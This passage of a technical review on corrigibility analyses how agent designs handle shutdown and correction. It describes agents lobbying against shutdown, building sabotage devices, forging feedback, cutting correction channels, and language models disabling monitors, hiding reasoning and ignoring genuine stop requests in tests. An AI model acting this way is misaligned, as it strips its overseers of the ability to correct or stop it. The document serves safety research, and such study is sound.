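Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. If $Z$ is the delicate part, the agent scores an action $a$ by

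$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how $Z$ would have turned out under a default action $\bar a$. Designers can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a default policy, by using a rule for how $Z$ normally develops, or by freezing $Z$ at its present value. With the reward function as $Z$, freezing gives the current-reward agent, and simulating a default policy gives counterfactual feedback. Causal indifference treats the instruction as delicate.

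In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into the river to get past. An agent that scores its plans as if the person stayed where they are takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent adapts and takes the short way.

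The same calculation gives the agent no reason to protect the person. If a railing would stop the person from falling in but lower the agent's score by 0.01, the agent wouldn't build it, because it scores every plan as though the person were still on the path. An agent that treats its user's judgement as delicate in this way will likewise accept no loss in score to keep that judgement well informed.

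The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that effects the agent doesn't aim for are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. For plans longer than one step, experiments alone can't determine what $Z$ would have been, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

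### Calculating the payment at the press

Another way to stop the agent from building the arm is to keep the compensatory reward but calculate it from the situation when the button is pressed. In 2025, a forum commenter argued that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and loses £1 for every minute he takes. Alice has a button that redirects him to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives £10 to cover the extra 10 minutes. Bob has no reason to touch the button, and he can't use it to escape a traffic jam, because the calculation includes the jam.

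That seems right for the narrow problem. But the commenter adds that Bob won't spend even a second on a route that would prepare him for both destinations. A causally indifferent Bob who gave them equal weight would take such a route if it saved more time on the way to the cathedral than it added on the way to the bridge.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses the same kind of payment and finds that it restores one motive of its own accord. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step, it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People decide after six steps that petrol cars should stop, and they press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build one car fewer and lobby to delay or hasten the press. At the press, it receives

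$$f_c(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x),$$

where $x$ is the state of the world at that moment. $V_N(x)$ is what an agent devoted to the old reward would go on to earn by that reward, and $V_S(x)$ is the same for the new reward.

Without the compensation, the simulated agent used any lobbying power it had to delay the button press, but it didn't lobby when the compensation was included. Holtman also simulated the arm that presses the button after a lost gamble. Under a formula based on that of Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%, whereas Holtman's agent refused any gamble with less than an even chance of winning.

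### Protecting the goal but not the machinery

Holtman's agent can alter its own reward function, and it judges such changes by the function it has now. Before the press, that function already contains the new reward, the payment and the rule for switching between them. The following figures are not in the paper but use its car values. Suppose the press comes with ten steps left, and ignore any discount for later rewards:

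| | Everything intact | Agent has altered the new reward so that it keeps building petrol cars | Electric production line has broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at the press | 200 − 100 = 100 | 200 − 100 = 100 | 200 − 0 = 200 |
| Later earnings, by the original new reward | 100 | −200 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | −100 | 200 |

The payment subtracts what a *faithful* follower of the new reward would earn. If the agent corrupts that reward, its real earnings fall but the payment stays the same, so it loses 300. If a press has probability $p$, the expected loss is $300p$, so the agent has a reason to protect the new reward as long as a press remains possible. In the simulations, it refused to change the new value of a petrol car to 1 or more, which could have led it to keep building them. It was indifferent to a change to 0.5, which would not have changed its behaviour.

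A broken electric line lowers both the faithful follower's earnings and the agent's, so the payment rises and the total stays at 200. In a simulation where the line was going to fail at step 10, the agent wouldn't give up one car to prevent the failure, and it built nothing afterward.

Holtman repairs this with a separate penalty of 10,000 at any step where $V_S(x)$ is below a set threshold. The agent then saves the electric line. The penalty also makes it choose a stoppable second petrol line over an equally expensive unstoppable one. But the penalty depends on what the new reward measures. A subagent that builds only petrol engines doesn't lower that reward, which counts finished cars, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to make that subagent stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can redirect anyway, because they will often be unsure which subgoals they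 will need later.

Shrinking the payment by 10% also made the agent choose the stoppable line. But it then lobbied for two steps to delay the press, much as one would expect from the incomplete cancellation Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed.

The agent can also be bribed to change its reward function. In simulation, six petrol cars were enough to make it delete its payment rule, after which it started lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the necessary bribe to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty could make an agent put a lot of resources into defences against giant meteorites or give in to implausible threats.

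The agent is still indifferent to disabling the button if doing so takes no resources, so Holtman recommends making it take a lot of them. For example, the agent could keep its old reward only while it receives signed messages from a control centre. Cutting the connection would then count as a press. This protects people from a failed channel without requiring the agent to repair it.

Holtman also found a subtler fault while trying to prove the design correct. The agent can raise its payment by lowering $V_S(x)$, the earnings of the imaginary faithful follower. To do this, it builds a device that reads the reward function in the factory's controller and sabotages electric production only if that function contains only the new reward. The real agent's function also contains the old reward and the payment, so the device never harms its production. In simulation, the agent built the device and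 then lobbied for an *earlier* press. Holtman's revised design calculates $V_S(x)$ as if the imaginary follower had the same physical reward function as the real agent, so no device can distinguish the two.

Neither version gives the agent a reason to tell people what they need to know. Holtman counts it as a safety benefit that the agent doesn't care how long society takes to discover and correct unwanted behaviour, but this indifference also means the agent won't help society discover it sooner.

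### A learner that ignores changes to its learning

The combined design of Everitt and colleagues is a direct learner that plans as if its way of learning will never change. It has one channel for ordinary feedback and another through which the designers can replace the learning process. The agent still has a direct learner's reasons to look after the first channel and is indifferent only to the second.

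The combined design limits the damage from a bad prior, such as the one that results from the sign error in Carey's example. The faulty robot would resist being reprogrammed if it were an ordinary direct learner, but under the combined design it has no incentive to prevent this. It may still prevent it by accident. Suppose the agent in the grid is about to deliver a diamond and expects 12 steps of reward, but the cable for changing its learning process lies across its route. Going around the cable would leave only 10 steps of reward, so the agent keeps to its route and damages the cable.

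Designers could send answers to the agent's questions and changes to its learning process over the same channel. The agent would then maintain the channel so that it could keep asking questions, which would also help preserve people's ability to change how it learns. This protection would be weakest when the agent is wrongly certain, because it would have no questions left to ask, and that is when people would most need to correct it.

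### Refusing updates at no cost

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes almost any goal and rewrites it so that the agent accepts changes. It begins with a surprising concession: the agent may refuse any update at no cost. Every action then has two parts, something to do in the world and a decision to accept or refuse updates. If $a_0$ means doing $a$ and refusing, and $a_1$ means doing $a$ and accepting, the new reward is

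$$R_C=\begin{cases}Q_G(a_0) & \text{if the agent chooses } a_0\\ Q_G(a_0)+\delta & \text{if it chooses } a_1.\end{cases}$$

Here $Q_G(a_0)$ is the total future reward the agent would expect under its original goal $G$ if it did $a$, refused updates and kept pursuing $G$, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting updates. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out. It is myopic, meaning it considers later rewards only through $Q_G(a_0)$.

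Suppose a target is worth 10. The direct route crosses a tile where a shutdown request arrives half the time, and pressing a button that blocks requests costs 2. With $\delta=1$, these made-up payoffs give:

| | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
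| Press the button first, accept updates | 8 | 9 |

If the original agent had to accept updates, it would press the button, because it would get 8 instead of 5. If it can refuse updates freely, pressing the button is a waste of effort. The transformed reward gives the agent credit as if it had refused, plus a little more for accepting, so it goes directly, without pressing the button, and lets people shut it down.

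Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if its goal were certain to survive updates from designated channels. Theorem 3.1 guarantees that the transformed version of any *basic* goal, one that places no intrinsic value on what goal the agent has, is corrigible. It also guarantees that, up to the first update request, the agent can do as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. This second guarantee requires that an action have the same results whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that the goal doesn't change. People who treat agents differently because of their goals would break this condition, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with corrigible agents.

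The basic transformation gives the agent no reason to make its successors correctable. In the construction project, disobedient machines would still be worth 0.01 more to the agent, and its bonus for accepting updates would be the same whichever machines it built. An extended version also lets the agent refuse updates on its successors' behalf, then imposes a penalty larger than anything it could gain from creating an uncorrectable successor. This works if the designers can identify all the actions that create such successors. Hudson assumes these actions are already listed and leaves a full definition of them for later work.

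### Testing the transformation

In Hudson's first experiment, a small neural network had to cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. Only one tile was a designated channel, which the agent was meant to leave working. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. When the designated tile was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% or 92% of runs, depending on whether the other tile was also active. The other versions accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that had no way to refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5% and 80% of runs, as the argument for free refusal predicts.

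The comparison with the other agents is weaker evidence than it looks. One version received a reward of 128 for accepting a shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, but it accepted in only 9% of runs. It evidently hadn't learned to maximise its reward, so its failure reveals little about the incentive the reward created.

In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them collect only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of updates, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful (96%), but less well where it was scarce (74%). Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit.

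Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming problems each. The models could pass the tests only by cheating, and a second model monitored their reasoning for signs of this. When the tested models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a version of the transformed goal in their instructions, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They cheated about as often as before, as intended, since the transformation isn't meant to improve the underlying goal. But the new instructions explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor, so the result mainly shows that they followed this instruction. It doesn't show how training on the transformed reward would affect them.

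### Accepting without asking

The bonus depends only on the agent's decision to accept, and the agent receives it whether or not an update ever arrives, so it has no reason to provoke updates or seek them. If asking "is this still the right goal?" carries a penalty of 0.1 and the answer could matter only through an update, the agent loses 0.1 by asking, because $Q_G(a_0)$ is what it would expect if it refused the update.

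The channel itself is no better protected. The transformation doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so loses it no reward, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel always reduces the agent's reward. If driving over the update cable saved the agent 0.1, it would earn $10.1+\delta$ by doing so and $10+\delta$ by going round, so it would drive over the cable. It also wouldn't give up any reward to repair a cable that had already broken.

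Hudson suggests that a motive to keep people informed can come from the original goal. A direct learner's goal might supply some of that motive, because the learner values answers that help it choose well even if nobody updates its goal. Transforming the goal should preserve the learner's reasons to ask questions and add a positive reward for accepting changes to the learning process, whereas the combined design of Everitt and colleagues only makes the agent indifferent to those changes. Hudson's experiments don't include a direct learner with a transformed goal. Such a learner would still have no reason to help people notice a fault in its prior, since noticing the fault would matter only if it led to an update.

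## Making informed human control an explicit aim

An agent with Hudson's transformed goal accepts corrections but won't help people notice that they need to make one. Designers could require this help explicitly instead of hoping another motive will produce it. Carey and Everitt do this by making the person's judgement part of their definition of a controllable agent.

### A person who knows when to say stop

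In the model, an AI system makes a decision, a person then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the system makes a second decision. The system counts as shut down only if everything it has set running also stops, so a system that tries to comply may still fail because of something it did earlier.

Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and can ignore the request if they do.

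Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is *obedient*, meaning that a request for shutdown always leads to shutdown. This must hold even for requests the person would not in fact make.
- It ensures that the person is *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.
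- It is *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would give the person an expected utility of at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would do great damage, and even a vigilant person would then have no reason to ask it to stop.

An agent that meets all three conditions never has negative expected value for the person. The proof sorts situations by what the person knows when deciding whether to ask:

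1. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down. The person gets what shutdown gives.
2. In every other situation, the agent's behaviour is at least as good for the person as shutdown.
3. On average, then, the person does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that this is worth at least 0.

With $U$ for the person's utility and $U_{\text{off}}$ for what it would be after a shutdown, this gives $\mathbb{E}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}]\ge 0$.

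Some made-up payoffs show why the proof needs each condition. Suppose half of the chatbot's users gain 1 if it continues, the other half lose 3, and shutdown is normally worth 0:

| | Users who benefit | Users it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The chatbot ignores requests to stop | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Harmed users don't realise they should ask | 1 | −3 | −1 |
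| Users have become dependent, so shutdown costs them 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

Obedience covers much of what an indifferent agent neglects, because it requires the shutdown request to reach the machinery and any subagents to stop as well. Vigilance covers the person's side of the channel, which causal indifference leaves out. A person who knows very little can still be vigilant by asking for shutdown every time, but better information lets them ask less often.

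The definition still allows some manipulation, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. It might also manipulate a person into being vigilant, if its other work does enough good to outweigh the harm. For example, a chatbot that frightened its users into watching it closely could meet all three conditions.

Constant supervision is often impractical, so designers might settle for an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*, and combined with caution it also guarantees a non-negative expected benefit. But one chatbot in their example achieves it by manipulating the user and then doing the opposite of what the user asks, which works because the chatbot has worked out what the user values. If the user came to care only about being obeyed,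 this chatbot would be worth −1 to them, and shutting it down would be worth 0.

An obedient agent that ensures vigilance avoids this problem. Carey and Everitt prove that it does at least as well as shutdown after any change in the person's values and behaviour, as long as the person stays vigilant. They also prove that only such agents have this guarantee.

### An algorithm that needs the person's values

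Their algorithm follows directly from the definition. It takes any reward function $R$ and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the three conditions:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P^\pi(\text{vigilant})=1,\quad P^\pi(\text{shutdown}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{request}))=1,\quad \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{\text{off}}]\ge 0.$$

If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one. But checking the constraints requires the person's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both depend on it, and designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt make this objection themselves. They don't regard an algorithm that needs the right utility function as a satisfactory solution, because correction was supposed to protect people from errors in the agent's utility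 function.

They suggest ways to approximate guaranteed vigilance. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, or the agent could learn to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could substitute for caution. It is unclear whether any of these would come close enough. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it needs a definition of shutdown. This is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network, because switching it off abruptly could be dangerous.

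### Five objectives in order of importance

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to do without the person's true utility function. The argument begins with an impossibility result about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. The environment offers such an agent three things:

- an off action, after which its reward is 0 forever
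- a way to rewire its reward, which then stays at more than twice the highest genuine reward
- states that people consider catastrophic but that still give positive reward.

The agent avoids switching off whenever it expects more than 0 reward from continuing. It rewires its reward whenever it can, because no genuine reward can match the rewired one. It will also pass through a catastrophic state to reach a valuable enough resource. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in all such environments.

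The theorem applies to an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. It doesn't apply to a current-reward agent, because that agent wouldn't count the rewired rewards. Nor does it apply if the agent gets a compensatory reward, because that would change the value of switching off, which the theorem fixes at 0.

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five objectives, for an assistant that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human's answer:

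| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for an answer, −1 for acting without one or switching itself off |
| 2. Access to the off switch | Minus the size of any change in the probability that the switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4. Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact |
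| 5. The task | Ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights that fall steeply enough for the earlier ones to dominate. Suppose $B=1$ and the impact score is always 0 or −1. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits instead of acting gains 14 on deference. It could lose at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, which is 13 in total, so it always waits. Similarly, an agent that lies loses 8 and could gain at most 5, and one that causes a side effect loses 3 and could gain at most 2.

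This holds regardless of what the assistant and the human know, even if the human makes mistakes. The file-deleting assistant in the partially observable off-switch game sometimes acted without asking because it valued only the payoff. Nayebi's assistant, by contrast, gets its reward for waiting even if the answer is uninformative.

In practice, the agent would have to learn these objectives from data. Nayebi proves that its chance of misbehaving in a single round is at most a constant times a measure of the errors in its objectives and planning. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so an error of 0.01 allows at most a 2.3% chance of failure. But the theorem requires the learned objective to be nearly right for every possible course of events, not just on average. Soares and colleagues object to explicit penalties because their wording leaves gaps, and that objection applies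 directly to this assumption.

Waiting for an answer also achieves little if the human approves everything. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human always says yes. The human gets −2 even though the assistant behaves perfectly. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average, and then applies the theorem of Carey and Everitt, who instead require the agent to make sure that the human is vigilant.

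Truthfulness alone does not ensure that the human is well informed. The assistant considers how the human is likely to respond to each true, low-impact message it could send, and picks the one that leads to the best task score. This helps if the task objective is right, but if the objective is wrong, the assistant has a reason to choose the truths most likely to get a bad plan approved.

The guarantees extend to many rounds, but only under stricter conditions. In the example, the weights alone are enough only if each step counts less than a third as much as the one before it. For agents that look further ahead, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards. The guarantee of a benefit over many rounds also requires the task utility the human can count on to be at least as large as the most any single round can give.

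Successors are correctable because the design copies the five objectives into each of them. If an attacker changes a successor's objectives, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though an auditor can check a limited number of steps.

### What a working switch is worth

Soares and colleagues left open how much effort an agent should put into staying correctable. An agent that makes no effort behaves like the indifferent agent and can build machines that disobey, while one that puts no limit on its effort might check its own off switch endlessly.

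Strictly ranking an agent's objectives doesn't solve the problem, because the task would affect the agent's choice only when two actions were exactly equal on everything ranked above it. Almost anything the agent does slightly changes the probability that its switch will work, so the task would hardly ever affect its choice.

Nayebi's weights avoid this by letting the agent trade the switch off against the task. With a weight of 5 on the switch and 1 on the task, reducing the switch's chance of working by 10 percentage points lowers the agent's total score by 0.5. If the other objectives are unaffected, a gain of 0.6 on the task outweighs that loss. This trade can't happen in the one-round game, where waiting never damages the switch, but it could matter over many rounds when the agent chooses which actions to propose.

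The formula also penalises repairs. If a switch works only half the time and the agent could fix it completely, the repair would change the probability by 0.5 and incur a penalty of 2.5, so the agent would leave the switch as it is. Penalising repairs seems unintended, since Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds forbids interfering with the switch but not repairing it.

Designers could instead reward the agent in proportion to the probability that the switch works. Suppose a switch has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, each check and repair halves that chance, and each check costs 0.1 in task reward. With a weight of 5, the first check is worth 0.25, the second 0.125 and the third only 0.0625, so the agent stops after two. Other weights give different results:

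| Weight on a working switch | Checks the agent makes |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 |
| Strict priority over the task | It never stops |

Any finite weight ends the checking, but designers still have to choose one. If they think there is a 1% chance of needing the switch, and a failure would then mean a loss of 500, the weight should be 5. Setting the weight this way has an advantage over relying on the agent's uncertainty, because the weight reflects the designers' doubts and doesn't shrink as the agent becomes sure of its goal. But the probability and the loss are hard to estimate, and the designers may later need to correct the weight.

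Carey and Everitt's constraints raise the same question of how much an agent should give up for human control. Requiring certainty means the agent must give up any amount of other value for control, and with real hardware and people, probably no policy could meet that requirement. Designers would have to accept something like 99.9%, and the figure they chose would determine how much the agent gives up.

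### The case for asking less

Thorstad wants to know whether people could stop an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. For them to be able to, the agent must shut down when asked in such circumstances, and it must not prevent anyone from asking. Otherwise, it should do its work competently.

Thorstad also drops the usual rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. This seems right, since the rule is meant for agents like the one that built an arm to press its shutdown button after an unlucky coin toss, but it would also discourage honest warnings. Requiring vigilance handles warnings better because the agent must then make sure that people ask for shutdown when they need it.

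The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will try to prevent a press. Thorstad also argues against this, replying that a request can change what an agent prefers. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and many agents would then prefer to stop.

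This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness. Carey's robot with the sign error learns nothing from an order to stop. Thorstad responds that an imperfectly aligned agent need not be so confused or indifferent that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that anyone who expects agents like that should argue for it. That is a fair demand when the warning gets through, but a warning reaches the agent only if the channel works and somebody knows to give one. The argument therefore depends on the repairs and the informed people that Thorstad leaves out.

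The remaining argument is that making agents safer can make them perform worse. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. In one small grid, pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it misses. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and thinks designers should establish how serious the danger is before accepting them. An assistant that waits for approval before every action would also be much less efficient, which is hard to justify if it can do little harm.

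### What tests of language models have measured

Researchers have now documented fairly well how current models respond to a request to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded sessions in which a model was working on a software task, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

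Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% for recorded conversations with real developers. An earlier round of tests, in which models had no way to check signatures, gave very different results. The researchers also hid fake requests in files that the models read as part of their work, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

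| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

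Without a signature check, the models most willing to stop were also the easiest to stop with a fake stop command. Reliably identifying the sender therefore seems to matter as much as willingness to obey.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In many of their explanations, the models prioritized unfinished work. When one order to stop mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 decided to finish its fix quickly.

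These tests measure obedience but not vigilance. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Other models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each session was an evaluation, averaging more than 90% for the benchmark sessions and 79% for the developer conversations.

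Researchers have also measured whether agents ask questions, though mostly questions about the task rather than about their goals. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks ambiguous or removed them. They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model context and carries out its tool calls. On average, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete or ambiguous tasks in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth.

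Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer from the same agents' results with full instructions. A run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task and keeps to all the constraints:

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Estimated gain in success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
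| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints, such as which data is off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 3.2 points |

Agents seldom asked when the constraints were unclear. A missing prohibition doesn't stop the work the way a missing goal can, so an agent that cares mainly about finishing has little reason to ask about it. Another possible explanation is that the agent had no sign a constraint existed when the instructions left it out. But the estimated gain was about the same, 3.1 points, when the instructions mentioned the constraint ambiguously.

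Models also vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 incomplete office tasks each and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time they might already have acted on a wrong guess. The tasks came from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which also varied how much of a drawback agents believed asking had. This is close to the trade-off in the off-switch game when sending messages has a drawback.

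No published test appears to measure whether language-model agents report or repair a broken safeguard. Hudson's experiments measured whether models left a working monitor alone, and Biyani and colleagues measured whether models stopped when told to. To test reporting, researchers could start with a monitoring log that has already failed, count how often agents mention it, and then make reporting the fault take longer and longer. The point at which agents stopped reporting it would show how much time they are willing to spend on staying correctable.

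## One decision worked through every design

We can calculate how much effort an agent that maximises a known quantity would put into staying correctable, whereas for a language model only a test can show this. Everitt and colleagues applied their rocks-and-diamonds grid to most of the main designs, but the user there stands on the shortest route, so asking requires no detour, and no channel can break. In the comparison below, asking reduces the agent's payoff and the channel can fail. The comparison is an original calculation rather than a published result, and it reuses the earlier payoffs for an agent that doesn't know whether $v$ or $w$ is the right utility.

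### The choices

Pursuing $v$ yields 1 if $v$ is right and −0.5 if $w$ is. Pursuing $w$ yields 3 if $w$ is right and −2 if $v$ is. The odds are even. The agent keeps a record of the person's answer, and it can:

- act at once
- ask the person, who knows which utility is right and answers truthfully, at a cost of 0.2
- write a forged "w" into the record, at a cost of 0.1.

In one variation, the line to the person is down, and the agent has to repair it before it can ask. In the other, the person may send the right answer without being asked, and the agent can block it by cutting the line, at a penalty of 0.1.

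Every penalty counts against both the agent and the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this to questions by subtracting the user's effort in reading and answering them from the shared reward. Measured by the true utility, the user gets 0.5 on average if the agent pursues $w$ without asking, and 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 if it asks first.

### What each agent does

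If an agent's reward depends on whatever answer is in the record, it values acting now at 0.5, asking at 1.8 and forging an answer at 2.9. It therefore forges, and the user gets 0.4. It won't repair the line, because it doesn't need the line to forge an answer. If the person is about to send an answer that would overwrite the forgery, the agent expects 2 from letting the honest answer arrive and 2.8 from cutting the line and forging, so it cuts the line.

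Making the learning rule unriggable is not enough to fix this, because such a rule can still accept an answer decided by a coin flip. If the agent can let a coin flip fill in the record for 0.1, it values that option at 1.9, so it prefers the coin to the person, and the user gets 0.275.

If the agent is learning a fixed unknown reward, neither a coin nor a forgery is evidence. Forging is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 1.8, so the agent asks. *Value of Information* (2026) states the general rule that an agent should ask when the information is worth more than what it gives up by asking. Here the information is worth 1.3 more (2 − 0.5 − 0.2), which is also the most this agent would give up to repair the line.

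Suppose the agent starts with $w$ as its reward and either receives compensation for any change or plans as if no change will come. It values acting at once at 3 and asking at 2.8, whatever the answer. If the compensated agent hears "v", it expects 1 from $v$ plus 2 in compensation, minus 0.2 for asking. Forging an answer or cutting the line would leave it with 2.9, so it does neither, and it does not repair a broken line. It acts at once, and the user gets 0.5. If the person sends the right answer without being asked, the agent follows it and the user gets 2.

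An agent that starts with $w$ and foresees a possible change of aim behaves much worse. A switch to $v$ would leave it with −0.5 as judged by $w$, so an even chance of correction is worth only 1.25. Cutting the line is worth 2.9, so the agent cuts it, as it would whenever the chance of correction was above about 3%. Getting the person to say "w" would suit it equally well if that also left it with 2.9. It would give up as much as 3.5 to stop an intruder from switching it to $v$, but nothing to restore the user's access.

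Suppose the counterfactual learner's default policy is to ask the person and wait. If the real answer is a reliable sign of the hypothetical one, this agent's figures match the fixed-reward learner's, and it asks. If it already knows what the person would have said, it expects 2 on average without asking. The user then does slightly better because nobody has to answer a question, but the agent has no reason to protect the line.

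Causal indifference, with equal weight on each instruction, also gives 0.5 for acting, 1.8 for asking and 0.4 for forging. This assumes that the imagined intervention sets what the person has decided, and that the agent still has to learn that decision. If the designers instead apply the intervention at the agent's receiver, the agent plans as if the instruction always arrives, so it expects 2 and neither asks nor repairs.

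Hudson's transformation keeps the original goal's ranking of actions, so an agent that starts with $w$ still won't ask for feedback, and an agent rewarded for the recorded answer still forges it. The transformation works best here on the fixed-reward learner, which then also accepts a change to its goal.

In the table, an unforeseen correction means that after the agent has settled on $w$, the person sees what this involves and unexpectedly tells it to pursue $v$. In the last column, the person makes no such correction.

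| Design | Steers the answer | Blocks a correction it foresees | Repairs the line | Asks | Accepts an unforeseen correction | User gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the recorded answer | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Learns a fixed reward | No | No | For up to 1.3 | Yes | If it trusts the correction enough | 1.8 |
| Starts with $w$, compensated or ignoring change | No | No | No | No | Yes | 0.5 |
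| Starts with $w$, foresees change | Towards $w$ | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual, answer unknown | No | No | For up to 1.3 | Yes | Only as evidence of the hypothetical answer | 1.8 |
| Counterfactual, answer known | No | No | No | No | No | 2 |
| Causal indifference | No | No | For up to 1.3 | Yes | Yes | 1.8 |
| Fixed-reward learner with Hudson's transformation | No | No | For up to 1.3 | Yes | Yes | 1.8 |

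The counterfactual learner that knows the person would have said "w" keeps pursuing $w$ after the correction. If the person was right to change their mind, the user gets −2 instead of 1.

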